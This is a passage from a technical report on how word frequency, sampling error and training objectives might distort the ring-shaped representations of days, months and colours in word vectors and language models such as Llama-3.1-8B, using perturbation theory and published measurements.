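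Word2vec normally uses separate vectors for centre words and context words. The extra term then depends only on the context word, so it drops out when we compare two centre words' inner products with the same context word. The vectors can represent the term through a component that all the centre vectors share and along which the context vectors differ. But the shape of the ring also depends on how training divides the inner products between the two sets of vectors, and with too few dimensions the vectors can't represent both the ring and the extra term accurately. So the extra term is proved to exist, but it is only plausible that it distorts the ring. Karkada and colleagues used the exponent of 0.75 in their word2vec runs and found leading directions that resembled those of a model without the extra term, but they did not vary the exponent separately.

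### Sampling error in small corpora

P_ij is estimated from a finite number of co-occurrences. If a pair co-occurs n times and the occurrences are independent, the logarithm of the count has a standard error of about 1/√n. Rare words have fewer co-occurrences, so their entries in the PMI matrix are noisier even if the underlying statistics are symmetric.

For the months in the example, this noise is small. In a corpus of 2.72 billion words, the size of Karkada and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus, a month at 0.03 percent occurs about 816,000 times. Each occurrence has 32 words within 16 places of it, so two such months would co-occur about 7,800 times by chance. If they are adjacent in the calendar, they would co-occur about 39,000 times, and the standard error of their PMI would be 0.005. For December and January, it is 0.0036. In a corpus a thousand times smaller, these errors would be 0.16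 and 0.11, large enough to make a ring visibly uneven.

These figures understate the sampling error, because mentions of a month cluster within articles and are not independent. An article about a winter festival may mention December and January together twenty times, and those twenty pairs carry less information than twenty pairs from different articles. Still, sampling error is unlikely to explain much of the distortion for months in a model trained on trillions of words. It matters more for rare colour names or large numbers.

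We can also distinguish sampling error from the other mechanisms by training a separate model on each half of the corpus. Sampling error should move a rare word further than a common one, but in a random direction, so the rare word should move differently in the two models. A systematic frequency effect should move it the same way in both.

Methods that factorise PMI directly have a further problem with rare pairs, whose extreme negative entries dominate the least-squares fit. In Karkada and colleagues' comparison, direct factorisation of PMI solved only 8.4 percent of the analogies.

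### Next-token prediction without an output bias

Du and colleagues leave the output bias out of their theorem, and models such as Llama and Mistral do not have one either. Without an output bias, the vectors must represent how common each word is.

Suppose the probability of day i in context j is proportional to P_i times a function of the distance between i and j. The logits are then a circulant table plus log P_i, apart from a constant for each context, which softmax ignores. Du and colleagues' proof includes a formula for the most economical vectors that produce a given table of logits, Z. The Gram matrix of the output vectors is proportional to the square root of the matrix ZZᵀ. If we write K for the circulant table with the average of each column subtracted, and ℓ for the list of log frequencies with their average subtracted, then

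ZZᵀ = KKᵀ + m ℓℓᵀ

where m is the number of contexts, seven in this case. With an output bias, the second term disappears and the Gram matrix is circulant. Without one, it is circulant only if all seven days are equally common, since ℓ would otherwise be different from zero.

The size of this effect depends on how large the frequency differences are relative to the other differences between logits. Suppose K comes from the invented week in the first section, with values of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 at distances of zero to three days, and one day is twice as common as the others. That day's output vector becomes 71 percent longer than it would be with equal frequencies. If the values in K are ten times as large, it becomes only 2 percent longer. In prompts where the context almost determines the day, such as "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is", the logits differ by large amounts, so frequency should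 hardly affect the vectors. It should have more influence where many days are plausible.

The calculation covers only seven tokens, seven equally common contexts and the last layer. It proves that the symmetry breaks in this simplified problem, but in a real model the vectors also have to work for tens of thousands of other tokens. Those tokens have log frequencies too, so a model could plausibly use a single direction to represent frequency across the whole vocabulary. The calculation doesn't show whether that direction would overlap with the plane of the days.

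### Rare classes and limits on vector length

Limits on vector length can break the symmetry even when each context has only one correct next token. The theory comes from work on classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into classes. If all classes are equally common, a well-trained classifier tends to end up with output vectors of equal length, separated by equal angles, a pattern called neural collapse. Next-token prediction is also a classification problem, with contexts as the inputs and tokens as the classes.

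Du and colleagues cite two papers on what happens when some classes are more common than others, by Fang and colleagues (2021) and by Thrampoulidis and colleagues (2022). Fang and colleagues described "minority collapse", in which the output vectors of rare classes become identical, so the classifier can no longer tell those classes apart.

Separating two classes requires longer vectors, and for rare classes the reduction in prediction loss is too small to justify the extra length. Suppose that, instead of a fixed limit on vector length, the training loss includes a penalty of λ/2 times the total squared length of the output and context vectors, with one context vector per training example. If two classes have n examples each and the same output vector, separating them slightly, by an amount t in the table of logits, lowers the prediction loss by t√n and raises the penalty by λt. The total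 loss falls only if √n is greater than λ. With λ = 10, two days with 64 examples each would share an output vector, while days with 400 examples each would have separate ones.

With a very small penalty, no classes merge, but the output vectors still have unequal lengths and unequal angles between them. Thrampoulidis and colleagues derived formulas for both. Suppose there are seven classes, and one has twice as many examples as each of the others. The common class's output vector is then 16 percent longer than the rest. The angle between it and each of the others is 101.2 degrees, and the angles among the others are 98.9 degrees. If all seven classes were equally common, every angle would be 99.6 degrees. So a twofold difference in frequency changes the lengths noticeably but the angles only slightly.

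Both results hold mathematically for classifiers, but their relevance to rings is doubtful. With one correct answer per context, seven equally common days end up equally far apart, so they can form a ring only before training reaches its final state. *Beyond Co-occurence* examined this earlier stage in a small controlled setting where every input had its own label. Inputs with shared attributes clustered early in training, although the labels did not reward this. With enough capacity and training time, the clusters disappeared and all the representations became equally far apart. If large language models still have rings at the end of training, they have presumably not reached this final state, and formulas that describe it may not predict how the rings are distorted. The experiment also used balanced labels, so it does not show how unequal frequencies would affect the clusters before they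 disappear.

### Does frequency show up in real word vectors?

Several of these mechanisms predict that common words have longer vectors, or that some shared direction tracks log frequency. Both predictions have theoretical and empirical support, but for whole vocabularies rather than rings.

Arora and colleagues proved in 2016 that the squared length of a word vector grows linearly with the word's log frequency, under a model of text in which the topic drifts slowly and word vectors point evenly in all directions. Karkada and colleagues avoid this strong assumption in their derivation. Their experiments show that length matters in practice, though rescaling the vectors in an analogy question to the same length made almost no difference. They concluded that rescaling helps mainly by preventing long candidate vectors from being chosen just for their length. They did not check whether the long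 vectors belonged to common words.

Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that word vectors share a large common component and have a few dominant directions, some of which track word frequency. Removing the common component and these dominant directions improved the vectors on tests of word similarity. But frequency does not have to be among the strongest directions. In the word2vec model that Karkada and colleagues trained, the top three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography. That model could still have a weaker frequency direction, because the published word lists cover only a handful of its 200 dimensions.

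Even a strong frequency direction across the vocabulary would not show that frequency distorts the ring of months, because the months have fairly similar frequencies. A twofold difference between two months is small compared with the range across a vocabulary, where "the" can be tens of thousands of times as common as the rarest words.

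## What distortion would a given frequency imbalance cause?

A frequency imbalance of a given size can distort a ring badly or hardly at all. The outcome depends on how frequency enters the vectors and on where the common words fall around the cycle. To calculate it, we can write the Gram matrix of the vectors as

G = C + E

where C is exactly circulant and E is a small table of departures from it. What follows is an illustrative calculation with invented numbers, not a published fit to a model.

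### How a small change in the table changes the ring

First-order perturbation theory gives the change in a matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors when the matrix changes slightly. It ignores terms that involve the square of the change. Bamieh (2020), in *A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory (using compact matrix notation)*, derives the two formulas we need. If v_k is an eigenvector of C with length 1 and eigenvalue λ_k, then

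new eigenvalue ≈ λ_k + v_k·(E v_k)

new eigenvector ≈ v_k + Σ_i [v_i·(E v_k) / (λ_k − λ_i)] v_i

The second formula adds a little of every other wave v_i to the wave v_k. The amount is the strength with which E couples the two waves, divided by the gap between their eigenvalues, so the same asymmetry distorts v_k more when the gap is small. For a symmetric matrix, Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019) show in *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors* that the first-order change in an eigenvector is at most the size of the perturbation divided by the smallest gap.

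The sine and cosine of a ring have the same eigenvalue, so the formula would divide by zero for that pair. Bamieh avoids this by choosing axes within the pair's plane that E does not couple, then summing only over waves outside the pair. This leaves out no distortion, because mixing the sine with the cosine only rotates the ring in its own plane. But even a tiny E determines which way the principal axes point, so their direction in a PCA plot does not indicate how strong the asymmetry is.

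### An extra term for each word

In the simplest case, E is diagonal, with entry e_j for word j. Geometrically, each word's vector gains its own component of squared length e_j, perpendicular to everything else. Independent noise in the vectors would have this effect on average, and the e_j would be larger for rare words if their vectors were noisier. Only differences between the e_j affect the symmetry, so we can assume that they average zero.

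Let θ_j be word j's angle on the ideal ring. The cosine wave of length 1 has entries √(2/L) cos θ_j, where L is the number of words, so its eigenvalue changes by

(2/L) Σ e_j cos² θ_j = (1/L) Σ e_j (1 + cos 2θ_j)

For the sine, the sign in front of cos 2θ_j is negative. The two eigenvalues therefore separate only if e_j has a second harmonic, a component that rises and falls twice around the cycle. Suppose the first circle of the months has eigenvalue 1 and e_j = 0.2 cos 2θ_j. The eigenvalues become 1.1 and 0.9, and the circle becomes an ellipse with an axis ratio of √(1.1/0.9) ≈ 1.11.

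That ratio compares the overall spread along the two axes, and it understates how uneven the plotted ring would look. The same e_j also couples the first circle to the third, which turns the ellipse into a less regular oval. With the exponential kernel at s = 0.25, the association between months fades to 37 percent over a month and a half, and the first three circles have eigenvalues of about 1, 0.5 and 0.3. The farthest month is then about 1.5 times as far from the centre as the nearest. The angles between neighbours range from 25 to 34 degrees, and the widest are next to the farthest months, where a true ellipse would have its narrowest.

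Now suppose that e_j rises and falls only once, as 0.2 cos θ_j. This is the first harmonic, as when one half of the year is more common than the other. The first circle's two eigenvalues stay equal, but E couples it to the second circle with a strength of 0.1. Dividing by the gap of 0.5 gives 0.2, so month j moves to a position proportional to

(cos θ_j + 0.2 cos 2θ_j, sin θ_j + 0.2 sin 2θ_j)

The radius is 1.2 times its original value at θ = 0, where e_j is highest, and 0.8 times on the opposite side. The angle between neighbours is 34.9 degrees next to θ = 0 and 23.1 degrees next to the opposite point. Solving for the first three circles without the first-order approximation changes the radii by about 0.02 and the angles by less than 2 degrees. The two eigenvalues are still equal, so comparing them would not reveal this distortion.

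A term of 0.2 is large for a single month. With this kernel, a month's squared distance from the centre averages 0.38 across all eleven dimensions, so the example changes it by about half. The effect on the ring is moderate because a circle's eigenvalue combines contributions from all twelve months.

The gap also varies with the kernel. If the association faded over six months rather than one and a half, the gap between the first two circles, as a share of the first eigenvalue, would be 0.71 instead of 0.50. The same e_j would change the radii by 14 percent rather than 20. With a gap of 0.25, the formula gives 40 percent, which is too large for a first-order calculation to be reliable. Gaps also grow when many other words share the seasonal pattern, which is part of Karkada and colleagues' explanation of why the circles remain when a few entries are changed.

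The months still form a perfect circle in the original plane, because their individual components are perpendicular to it. But PCA picks the plane with the most spread, which tilts towards the months with the largest individual components, so the ring looks uneven when projected onto it. Fitting the plane to other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", and then projecting the months onto it should remove most of this distortion.

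### The same frequencies in a different order

Suppose six months are common, with e_j = 0.2, and the other six are rare, with e_j = −0.2. We can arrange the same twelve values around the year in different ways. The table gives the first-order results for the kernel with s = 0.25.

| Arrangement | Eigenvalues of the first circle | Radii | Angles between neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common and rare months alternate | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.8 to 1.2 | all 30° |
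| Three common, three rare, three common, three rare | 1.13 and 0.87 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 21° to 35° |
| Six common, then six rare | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 18° to 39° |

The radii vary by about the same amount each time, but the spacing ranges from perfectly even to very uneven. When common and rare months alternate, each month moves straight in or out, so the angles stay the same. To predict the distortion, we therefore need the frequency profile, meaning the frequencies in calendar order. The overall spread of the frequencies, such as the ratio of the most common month to the rarest, is not enough.

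The same kind of profile also affects the twelve months and the seven days differently. A component of e_j that repeats m times per turn couples waves whose numbers of repeats add up to m or differ by m, so it separates the sine and cosine of the nth circle if m equals 2n. On a cycle of L words, a wave with L − m repeats takes the same values at the words as one with m repeats, so a component with L − 2n repeats separates them too. For the seven days, the second harmonic therefore separates the first circle's eigenvalues, the third harmonic separates the second circle's, and the first harmonic separates the third circle's. For the months, odd harmonics do not separate any pair to first order. A smooth difference between summer and winter months would leave all five pairs intact, while a similar difference between one side of the week and the other would split the days' third pair.

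### Longer vectors for common words

Frequency could instead rescale the vectors, which would affect the whole table, not only the diagonal. If common words have longer vectors, word j's vector is multiplied by 1 + a_j, and the entry for words i and j changes by about (a_i + a_j)C_ij.

If a_j = 0.1 cos θ_j, the longest vector is 10 percent longer than average and the shortest is 10 percent shorter. In the original plane, each month moves straight towards or away from the old centre, so the angles between neighbouring months, measured from that centre, stay at 30 degrees. But the average of the twelve points moves towards the more common months. Measured from the new average, the radii range from 0.95 to 1.05 and the angles from 28.5 to 31.4 degrees.

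PCA makes the ring look more uneven than that, because its plane tilts again. The tilt multiplies the distortion by (λ_1 + λ_2)/(λ_1 − λ_2). For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.5 this factor is 3, so two thirds of the distortion in the PCA plot comes from the choice of plane. The radii in the plot run from 0.85 to 1.15 and the angles from 25 to 34 degrees.

If the lengths vary twice around the cycle, as a_j = 0.1 cos 2θ_j, the eigenvalues of the first circle become 1.1 and 0.9. A diagonal term of 0.2 cos 2θ_j gives the same values, so the eigenvalues of the first circle alone cannot distinguish the two mechanisms.

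In the symmetric table, all the vectors have the same length, so normalising each one to length 1 before subtracting the mean restores the original ring exactly, apart from its size. Normalising does not remove a diagonal term, because it leaves each word's extra component in place and shrinks the rest of the vector by a different factor for each word.

Rescaling can also push words out of the ring's plane. The month vectors usually share a common component, which grows when a vector is lengthened. If this component is ten times as long as the ring's radius, lengthening a vector by 10 percent moves it a whole radius along the component's direction. Subtracting the mean doesn't undo this because the shift differs from month to month. Small differences in length can therefore produce a direction that tracks frequency.

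### A shared frequency direction

Suppose that a model has a frequency direction, given by the unit vector u. Word j's vector then gains βℓ_j u, where ℓ_j is its log frequency minus the average for the cycle and β sets the strength. If u is perpendicular to the original vectors, the table changes by

E_ij = β² ℓ_i ℓ_j

The points' heights along u have a total spread of τ = β² Σ ℓ_j². If τ is large enough, frequency ranks above the circle in PCA.

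A rough guide is to compare τ with the first circle's eigenvalue. The two are equal when the standard deviation of the heights is 0.71 times the ring's radius. A smaller spread can be enough if the heights line up with a wave that is already present. Suppose log frequency rises and falls twice around the year, in step with one of the second circle's waves. That wave's eigenvalue grows from 0.5 to 0.5 + τ. It exceeds the first circle's eigenvalue when τ is above 0.5, which requires a standard deviation of more than half the radius. Frequency then dominates the first principal component, and the ring appears on the second and third.

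If log frequency rises and falls only once around the ring, it doesn't produce a separate component, however strong the effect is. The heights it adds to the points follow the same cosine that already forms one axis of the ring, so the ring tilts and stretches along that axis. The ring's eigenvalues become 1 + τ and 1. With τ = 0.2, the axis ratio is 1.10, and the angles between neighboring points range from 27.8 degrees at the ends of the long axis to 32.3 degrees at its sides.

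The most common and the rarest month are then equally far from the centre, at opposite ends of the long axis. The radius correlates with how far a month's log frequency is from the average, in either direction. It has no linear correlation with log frequency itself, even though frequency causes the entire distortion, so a test of only whether common words lie further out would find no effect. A shared direction splits the first pair through the first harmonic of log frequency, whereas a diagonal term or a change in length splits it through the second.

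For a profile with several harmonics, the frequency pattern and the calendar pattern blend gradually. The invented week has eigenvalues of 1.25, 0.44 and 0.20. If one day is twice as common as each of the other six, and β is large enough for τ to equal 1.25, the first principal component has a correlation of 0.93 with log frequency, but about 70 percent of its squared weight is on the once-a-week cosine. Calling this component either "the frequency component" or "half of the circle" would be misleading.

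In GPT-2, the rings that Engels and colleagues found usually appear on the second and third components, behind an "intensity" direction. This fits the pattern of a strong shared direction, but the first component can also reflect other properties. For the names of US states in Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues left out the first component because it mostly separated two-token names from the rest. In Storan and colleagues' analysis of 188 stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2, the first component largely reflected whether an object was a star or a constellation. A ring's position among the components is therefore weak evidence about frequency.

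If u lies partly in the ring's plane, the shifts within the plane all run along one line, with common and rare words moving in opposite directions. One remedy is to estimate u from words outside the cycle and remove the component along u from every vector, but this also removes part of the ring. If u is at 60 degrees to the plane, the correction makes a perfect circle 13 percent narrower along one axis, so an ellipse that remains afterward may come from the correction itself.

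### How large are the splits and gaps in real text?

Storan and colleagues computed month vectors from text8, a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia, after filtering out most uses of "may" as a verb. The eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. The axis ratios are therefore 1.17 and 1.08. The gap between the two pairs' averages is 56 percent of the first average, so the value of 0.5 in the examples is realistic.

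They also measured how much of each component's squared weight belongs to a single circle. For the two components of the first circle, the shares were 0.99 and 0.86. A mixing of 0.2, as in the example where the radii run from 0.8 to 1.2, would give 0.96 for both. The component with a share of 0.86 is considerably more mixed than in the example, and the other is less mixed.

Frequency is probably not the main reason for this split. The vectors come directly from M*, so no training loss could give common words more weight, and the month counts ranged only from 2,771 to 3,650. A diagonal term alone could split the eigenvalues this far only if the months' diagonal entries differed by at least 0.9, in a matrix whose entries can only range from −2 to 2. Sampling error is a more likely contributor, since two months with 3,000 mentions each would fall within 16 words of each other only about 17 times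 by chance. Storan and colleagues did not test what caused the split. If an axis ratio of 1.17 can arise without frequency affecting training, an ellipse with that ratio in a language model is not, on its own, evidence of such an effect.

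## How uneven are the circles of days and months in real models?

The ring of days in Llama-3.1-8B is moderately uneven. Neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart, compared with 51.4 degrees on an evenly spaced circle. Storan and colleagues measured the months in word vectors computed from Wikipedia counts and found a median step of 31 degrees around the main circle, close to the even spacing of 30. The researchers did not compare the shapes with how common each day or month is, so these measurements don't show what causes the distortion.

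### The days in Llama-3.1-8B

Gupta and colleagues measured the angles with prompts like "It was {time} on {day}.", which combined 22 clock hours with the seven days. They recorded the residual stream at the day's name but do not say at which layer. PCA separated the two parts of the prompt almost completely. The first component, with 19.5 percent of the variance, follows the clock time. The second and third, with 13.5 and 11.5 percent, mostly follow the day, and the ring lies in their plane. After averaging over each day's prompts, the gaps between adjacent days range from 44.33 to 59.81 degrees, though an appendix gives 44.5 to 59.6. The narrowest gap is about 14 percent smaller than even spacing would give, and the widest is about 16 percent larger.

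We can also use the variances to estimate how oval the ring is. Differences between days make up 91 percent of the variance along the second component and 97 percent along the third. The days' spread along the two axes is therefore 12.3 and 11.2 percent of the total variance, which implies an axis ratio between 1.05 and 1.08. If the ring were an ellipse with that ratio, its gaps would range from about 48 to 55 degrees. The measured range is twice as wide, so most of the unevenness must take some form other than an oval, and comparing the ring's two eigenvalues would not reveal it.

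Gupta and colleagues give the range of the gaps but do not list them by day or report the radii. This matters because quite different causes can produce almost the same range. As an illustration, take the invented week from the first section and change it in one of two ways:

- **Longer vectors at the weekend.** Saturday and Sunday are the most common days, and common days have longer vectors. Length varies smoothly around the week, from 14 percent above average in the middle of the weekend to 14 percent below on Wednesday.
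- **A closer weekend pair.** All days are equally common, but Saturday and Sunday appear together more often than other neighbours, so their shared entry rises from 0.6 to 0.72.

First-order perturbation theory gives these gaps in the PCA plane:

| Neighbours | Longer vectors at the weekend | Closer weekend pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturday and Sunday | 58° | 44° |
| Sunday and Monday | 56° | 58° |
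| Monday and Tuesday | 51° | 49° |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 44° | 51° |
| Wednesday and Thursday | 44° | 51° |
| Thursday and Friday | 51° | 49° |
| Friday and Saturday | 56° | 58° |

Both weeks have gaps from 44 to 58 degrees, close to the measured range. But the gap between Saturday and Sunday is the widest in the first week and the narrowest in the second, and only the first involves word frequency. Listing Llama's seven gaps in calendar order could distinguish these two explanations. It would also show whether the model groups the weekend separately from the working days, which can't be determined from the range alone. Other researchers could make this list using the code that Gupta and colleagues have released.

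The order of the days is much more stable than their spacing. In Llama, the shortest loop through the averages for the seven days visits them in calendar order at every layer from 2 to 28.

### The days in ordinary text

Template prompts are artificial, so Gupta and colleagues also used FineWeb, a public collection of web text. They took 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a day's name, and recorded the layer-28 vector at that name. They used 16,879 excerpts to find the plane of the ring and the other 32,799 to study it. The points for each day were widely scattered. Their typical distance from the day's average was 0.65 times the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

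To find out what caused the scatter, they replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days. This gave seven vectors for each excerpt, all from the same preceding text. Subtracting the average of the seven from each one reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii. The preceding text therefore mostly moves all seven days together and largely preserves the ring's shape and orientation.

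This substitution is useful for studying frequency because it gives every day the same contexts and the same number of examples. In natural text, common days contribute more examples, and people write about Sundays and Tuesdays in different contexts, so an average combines the effect of the day with the effect of its usual surroundings. Any unevenness that remains after the substitution must come from how the model represents the days. Gupta and colleagues do not report the gaps for this version of the ring.

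Uneven spacing may not affect the model much. Gupta and colleagues made tiny changes to the layer-2 vector at the day's name and measured how much the layer-28 vector at the end of the sentence changed. They repeated this at 56 positions around the ring and 17 distances from its centre. The layer-28 vector changed least at the seven days. For changes along the ring, the response was 3.71 times as strong between the days as at them in Llama, 6.68 times in Mistral-7B and 1.34 times in GPT-2 XL. In Llama, the seven regions of low sensitivity extend towards and away from the centre, so the researchers call them spokes.

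Each of these regions is centred on a day's actual position. If one day sits a few degrees closer to its neighbour than it would with even spacing, later layers may still treat it as a distinct day. The regions are not evidence that the days are evenly spaced, because the researchers' coordinate around the ring assigns one seventh of a turn to the gap between each pair of neighbours, whatever the actual angle.

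The radius depends on which day the text names, how firmly the text commits to that day, and where in the text the vector is recorded. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that were undecided between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," and recorded the vector at the final full stop. When the sentence favoured neither day, the points were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when it was fully committed to one. They also found that the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at tokens after the day's name. If people mention Saturday more often than Tuesday but also more vaguely, Saturday could have a smaller average radius in natural text even if frequency had no effect. A comparison of radii should therefore use the same sentences for every day.

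### The months in Wikipedia word vectors

Storan and colleagues also tested how well an exactly symmetric table describes their text8 month vectors. For each distance between months, they averaged the entries of M* over all pairs that far apart. They then used the seven averages to predict the two leading circles and compared the predictions with the actual vectors. The results describe the statistics of the text, not the activations of a language model.

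| Measure | Month vectors | Exact symmetry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the variation in M* that the seven averages reproduce (R²) | 0.87 | 1 |
| Median step between neighbouring months, first circle | 31° | 30° |
| Median step between neighbouring months, second circle | 66° | 60° |
| Mean cosine between actual and predicted positions | 0.96 | 1 |

Distance around the calendar explains 87 percent of the variation in the table (R² = 0.87), which is the most direct test of the symmetry. The other 13 percent combines real asymmetry with sampling error.

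A median step is less informative, because a ring with a median of 31 degrees can still have some very wide or very narrow gaps. But the second circle must be noticeably uneven if the months go around it twice in order. Their twelve steps then add up to 720 degrees, so with a median of 66 degrees, the six smallest steps can average at most 54.

The cosine of 0.96 allows for sizeable errors. It covers the first four principal components together, which hold both circles. If the only errors were in the months' positions along the ring, it would correspond to a typical error of about 12 degrees, or 12 days of the year. The cosine also does not depend on the length of each month's vector, so it would not show that a month was too far from the centre in both circles by the same factor.

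Storan and colleagues compared this score with the scores they got after shuffling the month names. The shuffled versions had a mean cosine of 0.35, and 95 percent scored below 0.53. The comparison is strong evidence that the months are in calendar order, but it doesn't test whether they are evenly spaced, because a ring with clearly uneven gaps would also score far above the shuffled versions.

### A symmetry score for output vectors

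Du and colleagues scored how far the days' Gram matrix is from the nearest circulant matrix in models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They first subtracted the mean of the seven output vectors from each vector. They then found the nearest circulant matrix by replacing each entry of the Gram matrix with the average over all pairs of days the same distance apart in the week. The score is the size of the difference between the two matrices divided by the size of the Gram matrix, so zero means exact circular symmetry.

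They applied the same score to the context vectors from prompts such as "Today is Monday. Tomorrow is". They tested three models in the main text and four more in an appendix, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and GPT-2 XL. From these and other tests, they conclude that open models have symmetries consistent with their theory.

The score combines differences in length, uneven gaps and unusual pairs into one number, so it can't be converted into degrees. For example, the gaps in the two invented weeks above cover the same range, but the week with longer weekend vectors scores about 0.14 and the week with the closer weekend pair scores about 0.07. The longer vectors change every entry of the table a little, while the closer pair mainly changes one.

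For a table with the mean subtracted, the square of this score equals 1 minus the R² that Storan and colleagues use. For such a table, an R² of 0.87 would correspond to a score of about 0.36. By that standard, the text8 months are considerably less symmetric than either invented week, though part of the difference may be sampling error.

### Bends and spacing

Points on a ring can be evenly spaced even if the ring bends out of its plane. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) re-examined the rings of days and months that Engels and colleagues had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They rescaled every vector to length 1 and plotted three principal components instead of two. Both rings wind up and down along the third component, which a plot of the first two doesn't show.

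Modell and colleagues describe this as geometric distortion, but a symmetric kernel predicts some bending, as the saddle in the first section showed. They also suggest that bending might be useful because the layers of a model rely heavily on linear operations. If the model stores a concept's value z along a flat arc, a linear operation can read off z, but it can read off z² or z³ as well only if the curve extends into further dimensions.

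Their main theorem says when lengths along a bent curve keep their meaning. Suppose that for any two nearby points, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the things they represent, such as the number of days between two dates. The function g must be the same everywhere on the curve. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. For small d, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative, so the vectors are approximately

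√(−2g′(0)) × d

apart. The length of the curve between two distant points is the sum of many such small steps. It is therefore proportional to the distance between the things they represent, however much the curve bends.

The requirement that g be the same everywhere is a local version of shift symmetry. Word frequency would break this symmetry if, for example, similarity fell off faster among common words than among rare ones. But if frequency only made some vectors longer, this test would not detect it, because rescaling the vectors to length 1 removes the difference.

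The theorem is about continuous curves, and seven or twelve names leave wide gaps between points. Modell and colleagues therefore tested it on calendar dates, from "1st January" to "31st December", in an OpenAI text-embedding model. They estimated distances along the loop by moving between neighbouring points, and these distances correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. They did not run the test on the names of days or months.

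In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century form an open curve with recent years further apart than early ones, which does not fit the simplest version of the theory. The correlation reached 0.99 when the researchers measured time as log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. They chose this scale after equal spacing failed, and they did not compare it with how often text mentions each year. Word frequency could explain the uneven spacing, but so could a tendency for writers to distinguish recent years more finely.

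Correlations like these are also too coarse to rule out the unevenness in Llama's days. In the invented week with longer weekend vectors, the gaps range from 44 to 58 degrees. Distances around that ring still correlate at 0.98 with those around a perfectly even ring, because most of the variation in distance comes from whether two days are one, two or three steps apart.

### Spacing in activations and in outputs

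Unequal gaps inside a model might also appear in its answers. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer-28 vectors over all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through these averages.

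The researchers built a second curve from the model's output probabilities for the same questions. The model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the rest to its neighbours, so the outputs also form a loop in calendar order. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities by taking the square root of each probability and then computing the straight-line distance.

| Distance between activations | Correlation with distance along the output curve, days | Months |
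| --- | --- | --- |
| Along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| In a straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The activation loops seem far from flat, judging by the straight-line distances. If the outputs were evenly spaced and the activations formed a flat, even ring, these distances would have correlations of about 0.99 for days and 0.97 for months. The measured correlations are much lower, especially for months, which fits the bending that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral.

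The correlations for distance along the curve are harder to interpret. The 0.99 for days comes mostly from both loops having the same order, so we can't tell from it whether pairs of days with unusually narrow gaps in the activations also have unusually similar outputs. The correlation for months is lower, at 0.89, so some of the spacing in the activations may not carry over to the outputs.

Layer 28 is also close to the end of Llama's 32 layers, where activations translate fairly directly into output probabilities. Gupta and colleagues used the same questions but moved the vector at the day's name in layer 2. The answers changed little near each day and rapidly in between. The close match that Wurgaft and colleagues found in layer 28 may therefore not hold for the rings in early layers.

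A more basic difficulty with measuring shapes in activation space is that a model's behaviour does not determine the distances between its activations, as Picozzi (2026) points out in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. We can stretch or shear a layer's vectors with any invertible linear map, undo the change in the next step, and get the same outputs. For seven points in general position, some map of this kind would make the gaps even. In tests that did not involve days or months, Picozzi found that across ten models, the mean rank agreement was 0.88 between distances in output probabilities and 0.62 between distances in middle-layer activations.

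Radii and gaps are still meaningful. The theories in the earlier sections predict the Gram matrix in the coordinates that training produces, so those are the coordinates to test them in. But two models with differently shaped rings could behave identically, so an uneven ring doesn't prove that a model treats the days unequally.

### Day and month counts

We need word counts to connect any of these shapes to word frequency. In text8, the months range from 2,771 to 3,650 mentions, so the most common month is only 1.32 times as common as the rarest, compared with a factor of two in many of the earlier examples. If word2vec's negative sampling left a quarter of the log frequency in the inner products, this ratio would add a difference of only 0.07 between the two months.

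These counts come from encyclopedia articles. Llama's training data probably has a different mix of sources, and Meta has not released it, so even good public counts would only approximate its word frequencies. Applying the ratio of 1.32 to Llama would first require checking it against a broad sample of web text.

For the days, the 49,678 FineWeb excerpts would be a natural starting point, because each one ends in the name of a day. Gupta and colleagues give only the total, so we can't compare the counts for each day with the gaps in Llama. A breakdown by day would also need careful interpretation, because the researchers removed overlapping and near-duplicate excerpts. This could affect some days more than others, for example if many websites repeat the same opening hours.

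Neither Gupta et al. nor Du et al. relate a day's radius or angle to how often its name occurs. Storan et al. have the counts and the vectors for the months, but they report only how well the vectors match the symmetric prediction. They do not test whether the months that deviate most are also the most or least common.

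## Are colour and number representations distorted in line with word frequency?

Frequency shapes how language models represent numbers, and a training experiment shows that unequal counts are enough to cause the effect. But the effect is a repeating pattern along the number line, not an uneven circle. For colours, the question is open. Several researchers have compared colour vectors with human perception, but the colour studies discussed here do not test whether a word's place on the loop depends on its frequency.

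### What would an even colour loop look like?

The calendar fixes the distance between days, but hues have no agreed spacing, so researchers often use the CIELAB colour space as a reference. The distance between two colours in CIELAB approximates how different they look to people, who can just notice a distance of about 2.3 under controlled conditions. Its three coordinates are lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. Hue is the angle around the plane formed by the last two coordinates, and the distance from the centre of that plane shows how vivid the colour is.

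Other colour wheels space the hues differently. The colour pickers in drawing software often use a wheel called HSV, which puts six pure screen colours exactly 60 degrees apart. Converting the same six colours to CIELAB gives very different gaps:

| Neighbours | HSV | CIELAB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red and yellow | 60° | 63° |
| Yellow and green | 60° | 33° |
| Green and cyan | 60° | 60° |
| Cyan and blue | 60° | 110° |
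| Blue and magenta | 60° | 22° |
| Magenta and red | 60° | 72° |

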